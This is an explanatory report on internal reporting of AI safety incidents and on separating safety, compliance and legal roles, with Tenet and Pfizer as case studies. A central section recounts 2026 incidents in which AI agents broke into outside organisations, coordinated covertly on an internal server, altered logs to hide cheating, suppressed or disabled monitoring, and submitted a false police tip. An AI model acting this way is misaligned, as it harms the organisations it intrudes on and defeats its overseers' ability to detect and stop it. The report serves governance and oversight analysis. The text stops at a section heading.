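# Internal reporting of AI safety incidents and the separation of safety, compliance and legal roles

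## Internal reporting channels and the people who run them

An internal reporting channel lets people raise a concern within a company but outside the normal chain of command, through a hotline, an email address, or an officer whose job includes taking reports. Banks, hospitals and manufacturers have long run such channels, mostly for fraud, harassment and dangerous workplaces. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also need them for reports that a model behaves dangerously, that a team skipped a safety test, or that the company broke a promise about managing risk. The person who receives those reports is often also the head of safety, a compliance officer or a lawyer. Much of the argument about these channels is over whether one person can do both jobs fairly.

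Employees matter here because much of the evidence never leaves the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports that developers use new models internally, sometimes for a long time before releasing them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes outside evaluations of particular model capabilities and security certifications, but finds little evidence that anyone outside checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. An outside evaluator can discover that a model is dangerous, but would find it much harder to notice that nobody ran a test, or that someone softened a result before the executives saw it.

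Outsiders sometimes spot a problem. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments when it launched its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Fortune, 2026). But the launch was public, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so the group could compare the launch with OpenAI's framework.

Evidence from other industries points the same way. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 and found that at least 90% worked for the organisation they reported. Half made their first report internally. A large caveat is that the sample came from lists of famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in making the story public, so it provides little evidence about employees whose concerns were resolved internally.

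### The skipped test

Suppose a company's safety framework requires a test of each new model's hacking ability before release. A week after one model's release, a researcher looks for the test results for her own work and finds that nobody ran the test. Under company policy, employees report breaches of the framework to a particular officer, who also signed the approval for this release. The researcher cannot tell whether the officer knew the test had been missed or relied on a summary that wrongly listed it as complete.

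Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the same executive approves relevant deployment decisions and receives reports of noncompliance, although staff can choose another recipient.

The researcher's report is harder to classify. A misconduct report is a claim that someone broke a law or a company policy, and skipping a required test looks like such a breach. A safety concern is a worry about risk from the company's AI, whether or not there was a breach. She might think the model too dangerous to release even if the company had run every test. An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system, or a failure of the safeguards around it, caused or could have caused harm. If the untested model turns out to be good at hacking, the release was arguably an incident too.

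The label affects how the company handles a report. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for instance, an intentional violation of a safety policy counts as misconduct and can lead to an investigation. The policy also lists noncompliance with the company's safety framework as an example of a safety concern, and safety concerns get a review that OpenAI distinguishes from a formal investigation. So the researcher's report might take either path, depending on whether someone skipped the test on purpose, which she doesn't know.

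Her legal position can also depend on the label. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that existing whistleblower protections tend to apply only if the report concerns a protected topic and the person follows the established reporting procedure. A worry that involves no broken rule is the hardest to fit under these protections. The skipped test is easier to fit, at least in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

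### From intake to the board

Companies divide the work differently, but a report generally passes through intake, triage, a check for conflicts of interest, investigation, a decision, feedback to the reporter and, if the matter is serious enough, notice to the board.

The worst failure at intake, the point at which the researcher tells someone, is that she tells no one. Whistleblowers feared retaliation, meaning adverse treatment for reporting a concern or helping an investigation, in over 40% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied. The fear was reasonable, since between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Anonymous hotlines help, but in a specialised team they may help less than they appear to. If only four people had reason to open the test records, the officer can narrow the source of an anonymous report to those four.

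At triage, someone decides what the report is about, how urgent it is and who should handle it. A hurried reader could file the skipped test as a technical disagreement between researchers. Departments also fail to share information. According to a commentary published by JD Supra, the US Justice Department found human resources departments withholding complaint and investigation data from compliance staff, and suggested that chief compliance officers should have full access. Delay does more harm in the researcher's case than in an expenses fraud, because the public is using the untested model while her report waits.

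The company next checks for conflicts of interest, to keep the report away from anyone with a stake in the answer. A conflict is easy to miss, because the researcher may write only that "the hacking test is missing", without naming or accusing anyone. If the check only compares the investigator's name with the names in the report, it will find nothing, and the report will go to the officer who approved the release. Someone other than that officer has to determine whose decisions the report calls into question.

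The investigator then collects documents and interviews the people involved. An investigator with a background in employment disputes may not know whether another test covered the same risk, and the obvious people to ask are the safety team, whose work is under investigation. The questions can also reveal the researcher's identity.

Once the facts are established, management usually decides what to do about them. The company might run the test now, withdraw the model in the meantime, discipline someone or change its release procedure. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a pause is so expensive for a developer that the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the existing safety measures are adequate. Managers may also accept the finding and then change nothing. According to Bloomberg Law, American prosecutors look for this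 when they assess a company, considering how quickly it responded and whether it monitors what happens after an investigation.

The company should then reply to the researcher. It may be unable to tell her everything, since other employees have privacy rights and its lawyers may want to keep their advice confidential. But if it says nothing, she may take her concern outside the company. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of first reports went to someone outside the organisation, compared with over 80% of last reports. The data don't show that silence caused the increase, but an employee who hears nothing seems to have little reason to keep using the same channel.

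Notifying the board matters because it can overrule the executives. But Schuett notes that non-executive directors work part-time and rely on executives for information. If the officer who approved the release also writes the board's summary of reports, the directors may see the skipped test described as "one procedural matter, resolved", or may not learn of it until after the next release.

### Who the officers are

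Job titles vary between companies, so someone reporting an incident needs to know what each person's job is and who can give that person orders.

| Role | What the person is for | Whom the person answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | Oversees the testing of models, judges their risks, and advises on releases or approves them | Usually the chief executive or another senior executive |
| Compliance officer | Checks that the company obeys the law and its own policies; often runs the hotline | The chief executive or the general counsel, sometimes with direct access to the board |
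| General counsel | Advises and defends the company as its chief lawyer | The company as client, in practice through its chief executive and board |
| Data protection officer | Monitors the use of personal data in organisations where EU privacy law requires the post | The highest level of management, but without taking instructions on how to do the monitoring |
| Internal auditor | Tests whether the company's controls work | The board, usually through its audit committee |

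Advising on a release and approving it are different roles that are easy to confuse. OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board committee that can delay a release. A safety lead who recommended the hacking test but was ignored by executives would be a useful witness for the researcher, whereas one who signed the approval would have a reason to defend that decision.

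The data protection officer would have little to do with the skipped test unless it concerned personal data, such as whether the model repeats private details from its training material. The internal auditor could have a larger role. Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers because it is independent of management but inside the company, so they could report dangerous capabilities without spreading sensitive information. He concedes that this is not a typical job for auditors and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. From the public information he had, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. That information dates from 2023 and 2024, and pressure for internal oversight has grown since. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Gomez and colleagues explain, signatories must assign responsibility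 for assessing whether their risk management works and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

### Legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from courts and regulators. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court applied it to conversations between a company's lawyers and employees below top management, where the purpose was to obtain legal advice for the company.

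The privilege belongs to the company. If the researcher tells the general counsel about the skipped test, the company decides whether anyone outside will read the lawyer's notes. She cannot release them herself or stop the company from giving them to a prosecutor, even if they make her look bad. The privilege covers only the communication, so a regulator can still demand the test records, and what she already knew doesn't become privileged because she told the lawyer.

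A decent argument for the rule is that companies would have a reason not to inquire, or not to write anything down, if they expected every internal inquiry to become evidence against them. But the rule also gives them a motive to run investigations through the legal department even when an auditor or compliance officer would be better placed, because an inquiry usually isn't protected unless a lawyer directs it.

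Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Under the 2026 version, the compliance team manages the hotline. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto makes a broader objection in *Honest Corporate Disclosure Dims Under New DOJ Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, arguing that the internal channels American prosecutors encourage make cover-ups easier and fail to give employees the notice that lawyers' professional rules require. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the argument, but its point about notice is fair, because an employee who thinks the company's lawyer represents her may say things she would otherwise have told only her own lawyer.

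### The three lines model

Most listed companies, and financial firms especially, organise these roles using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version. First-line staff own the risks because they make and deliver the product. Second-line staff monitor the risks, advise on them and challenge the first line. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of both. At an AI developer, the first line would include the teams that train and release models. The second would include the compliance officer and, in most arrangements, the safety lead. Management and internal audit each report to the board, as *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) sets out.

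Under the IIA's model, one person can hold both first-line and second-line responsibilities. The IIA describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. The rule is stricter for auditors, who must decline to give assurance on activities they run or have recently run. An officer who approves releases and also monitors compliance with the safety framework could therefore fit within the model, but could not give the board independent assurance that the release was in order.

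An auditor might also catch a skipped test without waiting for a whistleblower. Checking that a required result exists takes much less expertise than judging whether it is correct. Gomez and colleagues include release gates, the checks a model must pass before release, among the governance controls that internal audit could examine. They rate governance audits as cheaper and less disruptive than audits of the models themselves.

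### Three conflicts of interest

Someone has a conflict of interest when their position gives them a reason to decide a matter on something other than its merits. An officer can have one while acting in good faith.

The officer in the example has to judge their own work, because finding that the missing test mattered would mean the approval was a mistake. The combined role still has advantages, since this officer understands the tests and may be able to halt a deployment the same afternoon, whereas an outsider could spend weeks learning what the test was for. That seems a good reason to let the officer receive most reports and to ask the officer for facts about this one, but it doesn't justify letting the officer decide whether the approval was sound.

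Sending the report to the general counsel avoids that problem, assuming the lawyer had no part in the release, but the lawyer's client is the company, whose interests may differ from the researcher's. Their interests often coincide, since a company usually benefits from learning early that its model is untested. They diverge if the omission broke the law. The researcher may then want a regulator to know, while the lawyer's duty is to protect the company, which can include arguing that no violation took place.

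A compliance officer might have neither difficulty and still depend on the person under suspicion for pay or promotion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, a list of questions for prosecutors, covers whether compliance staff report to anyone on the board, whether senior managers attend their meetings with the board, who reviews the compliance function's performance and who sets its pay. If the company moves the decision about the skipped test from the approving officer to a compliance officer whose bonus the approving officer sets, nobody is judging their own work, but the approving officer can still influence the result. The company would have to give the bonus decision to someone else as well.

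## How the 2026 agent incidents were found, escalated and disclosed

In 2026, several developers learned that their AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks) had entered other organisations' computers without permission. The most detailed account concerns OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI told the public eight days after the attack ended, but some of its staff had seen agents using the internet without permission more than six weeks before it began.

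### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI described the sequence of events in a 38-page technical report on 26 August. In May, agents in its training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that OpenAI ran for a different purpose. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and saw that agents had reached the internet against the rules of their environment. In its account of that month, OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whether the team told anyone.

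On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice in its chronology. The staff may have taken the alarm as a sign that the test was working, since a hacking test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking.

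A week later the server failed. Responders who investigated on 5 July found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline the same day and reported the vulnerability on 6 July to JFrog, which makes the server's software. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

Responders found the message board on 27 June, but word of it had not reached their department's leaders when the tests restarted. OpenAI said the board's existence was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that point.

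A hotline would probably not have fixed this. The responders had no obvious reason to fear retaliation, and they weren't accusing anyone of breaking a rule. Their difficulty seems to have been closer to the labelling problem in the skipped-test example. OpenAI acknowledges that behaviour like this does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". OpenAI repaired the server, as anyone treating the behaviour as a security problem would. Treating it as a safety concern would also raise the questions of why agents working on separate tasks were cooperating and whether the company should keep training the model. The question about training mattered because the agents that built a new message board on 8 July had trained while the old one was available.

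According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI puts it more mildly, accepting that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' version seems more accurate for 27 June, because responders saw the signal, understood a good part of it and let the test continue. It's harder to judge the team that saw the messages in May without knowing whom it told.

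### From the attack to the announcement

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack itself. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to a blog post by Dubach that draws on the company's chronology. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but didn't know who was responsible.

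The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were the likely attackers.

The alert that led OpenAI to connect its hacking tests to the Hugging Face incident came on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, but saw no link to Hugging Face at that point. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two incidents were probably connected, and told the public on 21 July.

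| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see unauthorised internet use; attack on Hugging Face begins | About 26 May to 11 July | About 46 |
| On-call staff let the test continue; attack begins | 27 June to 11 July | 14 |
| OpenAI restarts hacking tests; attack begins | 7 July to 11 July | 4 |
| Attack begins; Hugging Face cuts off access | 11 July to 13 July | 2 |
| Attack begins; Hugging Face tells the public | 11 July to 16 July | 5 |
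| Attack begins; OpenAI receives the alert that leads to its discovery | 11 July to 19 July | 8 |
| OpenAI receives that alert; OpenAI tells Hugging Face | 19 July to 20 July | 1 |
| OpenAI receives that alert; OpenAI tells the public | 19 July to 21 July | 2 |

OpenAI disclosed quickly once it had made the connection, before it had everything under control. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but they found another copy in use and shut it down on 29 July, eight days after the announcement. Almost all of the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened, so a legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, as California's does, would have done little to shorten it.

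Late discovery also left OpenAI exposed. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used what the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems.

It is less clear when the executives knew. OpenAI says the teams in its company-wide response reported regularly to executive leadership, but it places this after staff had identified the scope of the activity and gives no date. An executive who had heard about the agents' internet access in May would have much more to explain than one who first heard on 20 July and had about a day to approve the announcement.

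### Why the evidence went unread

Plenty of evidence existed while the attack was under way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour together. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

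OpenAI also had an automated system that it uses in its products to review what agents do. It had not attached that system to the hacking test, because the test was meant to measure the models' abilities without the usual safeguards. When OpenAI later ran it over records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. It is reasonable to switch off safeguards that would make a model refuse the test, but it's much harder to see why OpenAI needed to leave out a reviewer that could have warned staff without interfering with the model.

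The agents sometimes altered their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating. According to OpenAI, they were highly explicit about these attempts in their written reasoning, so a person or program reading it could have caught them. Such evidence may be harder to find in other cases. The Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that California's lawyers cite an October announcement by OpenAI that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

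*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has also told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain those models. If an agent can silence its monitor, the company has to rely on an employee noticing something odd, as the team at OpenAI did in May. That employee then needs to be able to report it to someone with the authority to stop the run.

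### The other incidents

California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Four advocacy groups describe what appears to be the same incident in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate lawsuit against five AI companies. They allege that an agent gained unauthorised access to a government healthcare database, and cite news coverage from 23 September, at least 85 days after the June incident. If someone at OpenAI had recognised the intrusion at the time, the company would have known before the Hugging Face attack that its agents could get into an outside organisation's systems.

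On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, Anthropic reported that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 6 August, Meta acknowledged that one of its models had accessed the internet on its own and hacked another company, according to a news item carried by SHOOTonline.

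| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 5 and 10 from the start of the attack |
| OpenAI and the Australian government | June | By 23 September, from the press | 85 to 114 |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 30 July, from Anthropic | 91 to 120 for events in April |

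The ranges are wide because the starting dates are known only to the month. Even so, the Hugging Face attack became public much sooner than the others. It was also the only case that the victim disclosed first, so it became public whether or not OpenAI ever made the connection.

The order of events suggests that OpenAI's announcement in July led other developers to search their own records. If so, they may have found intrusions that nobody had noticed, or staff may already have known about some of them and never reported them to management. The dates don't show which happened. Better monitoring would help with intrusions nobody noticed, but it would do little for a company whose staff had seen the problem and kept quiet or been ignored.

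More cases became public in the autumn. The advocacy groups in the Platkin LLP suit refer to a false tip about an unsolved murder that an agent submitted to the Philadelphia police, and to an agent that obtained Georgia vote-count data from behind a paywall. The news stories they cite, dated 12 and 25 October, attribute both incidents to Anthropic's models. As the Philadelphia case shows, an affected organisation can have the evidence and still not understand it. A police officer reading such a tip has little reason to suspect that an AI wrote it, and may depend on the developer to find out and explain.

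The groups also refer to reports that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of attacks and losses of control. These numbers mix incidents of very different seriousness and count cases under investigation, so they are a poor guide to how many organisations the agents harmed.

### Changes to escalation at OpenAI

In its August report, OpenAI promised to add to its existing plan for AI safety incidents a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Staff will have to escalate certain kinds of behaviour, including attempts to get around the limits of a test environment, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to get past another company's security controls. Each level of severity will have a set response.

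Responders had evidence on 27 June that agents were coordinating, and had seen those agents use the server to reach other systems. The new procedure would probably have required them to escalate this, provided OpenAI set the severity thresholds low enough. The procedure is meant to cover employees' observations as well as automated alerts, so it would probably have caught the May observation too.

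OpenAI also committed to specifying which teams must take part in a response, and who can decide to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify an affected party or allow work to resume. This commitment suggests that the on-call staff in June had no firm rule about when to stop a test or who else had to agree. The August report describes the decisions but doesn't name the officers who will make them. It also doesn't explain what an employee should do if she thinks the person with authority to stop a test has wrongly let it continue. She would presumably have to use the company's general channel for raising concerns.

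The decision to notify outsiders went reasonably well in July, and the disclosure to JFrog earlier that month was also fast. Security teams have long experience of reporting a software flaw to its maker, and OpenAI's staff had a flaw to report on 6 July. They had no comparably familiar routine for reporting that OpenAI's own agents might be dangerous to other people.

OpenAI hired outside lawyers for the investigation and retained technical experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist them. This strengthens any claim that the experts' work is legally privileged, though OpenAI still published a great deal of technical detail. The arrangement matters more for what OpenAI has not published, such as what responders told their managers in June, because the company may be able to withhold the experts' communications about it.

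OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board both reviewed the investigation and the repairs. The advisory group's normal work includes judging whether safeguards are adequate. OpenAI doesn't say whether the group had approved the safeguards around the hacking test. If it had, it was reviewing its own decision, and the board committee and the outside reviewers were better placed to criticise that decision.

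On 16 September, OpenAI changed its approach to public disclosure, promising under a new framework to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, which cites Reuters. The standard is sensible for agent incidents because the messages that staff saw in May would have looked rather unimportant to most people. But it applies only after someone inside the company has recognised an incident and reported it.

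### California's lawsuit

Meanwhile, 15 states demanded an explanation of the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At the end of September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, California served an investigative subpoena (a legal demand for information), according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

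On 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance, a legal wrong that covers conduct harmful to the community at large. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them to be true but has yet to prove them.

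California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and had a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's technical report gives considerable support to the claim about missed signs. It gives less support to the claim about culture, because the decision to continue the test on 27 June could have come from commercial pressure or from an honest misreading of the evidence.

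Accounts of the discovery also differ. According to California, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the technical report, OpenAI attributes the discovery to its own alert on 19 July and its approach to Hugging Face the next day. The accounts may differ partly because they refer to different discoveries. OpenAI's tools detected agents misbehaving inside its systems, and information from Hugging Face then helped it identify the outside victim. OpenAI staff had already seen unauthorised internet use in May.

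California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, but IBTimes UK points out that these are incidents OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

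The state complains that it has received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, the documents would be of limited use for studying escalation. Messages to outside organisations can show when OpenAI notified them, but are unlikely to show who inside OpenAI first raised the problem or who decided that the test could go on.

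OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. These reports are more detailed than what companies usually disclose after a breach, but they mostly concern one incident, and California is asking about more than 80.

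The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations differently, for example by misleading statements, but the order to change its testing would probably still matter more than the penalties. In his newsletter of 22 November, Bonta repeated the accusation that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court had ruled on these allegations when he filed the suit.

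Employees could supply some of the information California says it lacks. The attorney general's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Staff may hesitate to do so after OpenAI dismissed three employees. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company maintains that they mishandled sensitive information.

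In late November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether their unreleased models were too dangerous to release or even to continue training, according to Daily Sabah. The sources may well have raised the same concerns internally first, so their decision to speak to a reporter doesn't show that the companies' internal reporting channels failed. But it meant the public heard about the concerns while the companies were still deciding what to do with the models.

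## Compliance officers and general counsel in American companies

For more than twenty years, American hospitals and drug companies have argued over whether the general counsel, a company's chief lawyer, may also be its compliance officer or that officer's boss. Either arrangement gives someone whose job is to protect the company a permanent role in finding out what it has done wrong. OpenAI gave lawyers such a role temporarily when it hired them for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

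### Tenet and Pfizer

Christi Sulzbach was both general counsel and compliance chief at Tenet Healthcare, then the second-largest hospital operator in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tenet's Top Legal Counsel Resigns*. By September 2003 three federal agencies and the Senate Finance Committee were investigating Tenet's business practices. The committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, wrote to Tenet on 8 September about the "stench of conflict" in Sulzbach's position. As general counsel she had to defend Tenet against accusations that it broke federal rules, and as compliance chief she had to make sure it followed them.

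The two jobs came into conflict after the FBI raided Tenet's hospital in Redding, California, in October 2002, over suspicions about two doctors' heart procedures. Three days later, Sulzbach spoke to investors on a conference call. The Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley Urges Tenet to Provide More Documents to Committee* (2003) reproduces some of her remarks. She said the hospital believed it had the right processes to ensure that all its care was appropriate, and she promised an independent review of the patients' records. A company's defender would naturally reassure investors, but a compliance chief could hardly have known yet whether the processes worked, because the review hadn't started. The following August, Tenet agreed to pay $54 million to settle allegations that doctors at Redding had performed unnecessary heart procedures.

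None of this shows that a separate compliance chief would have caught the problem sooner. Tenet Healthcare had already promoted a new compliance chief, who reported to a committee of the board, when it issued a press release on 5 September, three days before Grassley's letter. Sulzbach announced her resignation later that month.

Splitting the compliance and legal posts didn't make Tenet more open. In October it refused to give the Senate committee the findings of Mercer, the consultancy it had publicly hired to review its Redding hospital, saying legal privilege protected them. Senator Grassley complained that Tenet had willingly shared Mercer's findings about a different hospital. When Tenet hired a new general counsel in December, Grassley was still "skeptical" that the company was changing, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley on Tenet Healthcare Replacing Its Top Lawyer*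 (2003).

In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle criminal and civil allegations that it had illegally marketed several drugs. The government also insisted that the company's general counsel no longer oversee compliance. Pfizer agreed to this in a corporate integrity agreement, a contract in which a health care company promises reforms to the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). The ABA Journal's *Pfizer GC Loses Compliance Chief Role Under $2.3B Drug Marketing Settlement* says the change was meant to eliminate conflicts of interest and to stop the company's own lawyers from reviewing or editing reports.

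Pfizer's agreement with HHS OIG barred the chief compliance officer from being the general counsel or chief financial officer, or working under either. The compliance officer had to belong to senior management, report directly to the chief executive, and report to the board's audit committee at least quarterly. The officer could also go to that committee at any time, which would help if an executive tried to keep an issue off the quarterly agenda.

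A later agreement between Pfizer and HHS OIG (2018) went further, forbidding the compliance officer to act as a lawyer for the company in any capacity or to supervise its lawyers. But the government has not always required this separation below the chief compliance officer. Under Pfizer's settlement of a foreign bribery case with the Justice Department, the compliance heads of its business units could report through either the chief compliance officer or the general counsel. Prosecutors seem to have cared most about who had access to the chief executive and the board.

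### The inspector general's advice

For years the inspector general demanded separate compliance and legal roles mainly from companies that had already got into trouble. Hall Render's *OIG Issues Highly Anticipated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) describes this separation as a concept that came largely from integrity agreements. The inspector general had addressed the two roles more generally in a July 2004 publication for hospital boards, summarised in Crowell & Moring's *OIG Issues Corporate Compliance Guide for Boards* (2004). In November 2023 the office recommended separation to the whole health care industry.

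The HHS Office of Inspector General's *General Compliance Program Guidance* advises that a compliance officer should not lead or report to the legal or finance department, give legal or financial advice, or supervise anyone who does. The officer should report to the board, or to the chief executive with independent access to the board. The guidance's stated reason is that other duties might impair the officer's ability to find and raise risks.

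The advice about operations gets less attention but may matter more to AI developers. The inspector general says compliance officers should not be responsible for delivering care or billing, and warns that even involvement in contracting can create a conflict. The nearest equivalent at a frontier developer is building and releasing models. By the same reasoning, an executive who approves releases should not run compliance, even if that executive is not a lawyer.

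The inspector general is less strict about combining the compliance and privacy roles, treating this as a problem of workload rather than a conflict of interest. A compliance officer may also be the privacy officer if the company provides enough staff and resources for both jobs.

The advice includes giving employees several independent ways to report, so that a supervisor can't divert a complaint, and not making them go to their manager first. The compliance officer should log every report, along with the investigation's findings and the company's response. When lawyers lead an investigation into health care compliance, the compliance officer should stay involved. The board should meet the officer at least quarterly and hold part of each meeting without other executives present.

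*Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* (Kusserow, 2023) reports that the chief lawyer oversees the compliance officer in 15% of organisations. Kusserow, a compliance consultant, calls this arrangement unacceptable. His figure gives a rough idea of how common it is, but does not show whether those organisations handle reports any worse.

### What prosecutors and judges reward

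In its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, the U.S. Department of Justice has had prosecutors compare compliance staff with other departments in pay, rank, resources and access to decision-makers. Prosecutors also ask how often compliance staff leave and what part they play in strategic decisions. A compliance officer with direct access to the board but a junior title and no budget would do badly on these questions. The department doesn't tell companies to separate the posts of compliance officer and general counsel.

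Under the September 2024 edition, prosecutors also ask where the compliance function sits (within the legal department, for example), whether the person who runs it has other roles, and why the company chose that structure. A general counsel could therefore run compliance and still satisfy a prosecutor, but the company would need a good reason for the arrangement.

The Justice Department changed much of its corporate enforcement policy in 2025 and 2026 but kept this framework. Its March 2026 department-wide enforcement policy kept the same standards for remedying misconduct, including an effective compliance programme, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. In late November, Legal 500's *What Prosecutors Look For In A Customs Compliance Program* (2026) still described the Evaluation as the prosecutors' standard. Mondaq's *Despite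 Reduced Enforcement Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* cites a department official, Marnee Rand, who said in March that companies should start improving compliance once they understand the cause of a problem, without waiting for settlement talks.

On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department, in *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), announced criteria for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence". Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) explains that this is the department's term for advanced AI. Frontier developers, like banks and drug companies, can now expect prosecutors to take an interest in their compliance programmes.

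When a company is convicted of a federal crime, the judge uses the Sentencing Guidelines to calculate a range for the fine. The judge starts with a base fine, often the gain or loss from the crime, and multiplies it by a range that depends on a culpability score. The score starts at 5, which gives a multiplier of 1 to 2. An effective compliance programme subtracts 3 points, which lowers the multiplier to between 0.4 and 0.8. If the base fine is $10 million and nothing else affects the score, the programme reduces the range from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

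A company loses this discount if it unreasonably delays reporting the crime to the authorities. It also generally loses the discount if a senior executive took part in the crime, condoned it or was wilfully blind to it. The exception is a company whose compliance programme caught the crime before outsiders did and which reported it promptly. The company qualifies only if the people running the programme report directly to the board or one of its committees, and were not involved in the crime or wilfully blind to it.

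The Guidelines allow a general counsel to run the compliance programme. But the exception gives companies a financial reason not to give that job to anyone who makes risky decisions, because a compliance head who also makes such decisions is more likely to be implicated in a crime. If the officer who approved the release in the skipped-test example also ran compliance, and skipping the test turned out to be part of a crime such as defrauding investors, the company could lose the discount because of the officer's involvement.

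### The duty to pass warnings upward

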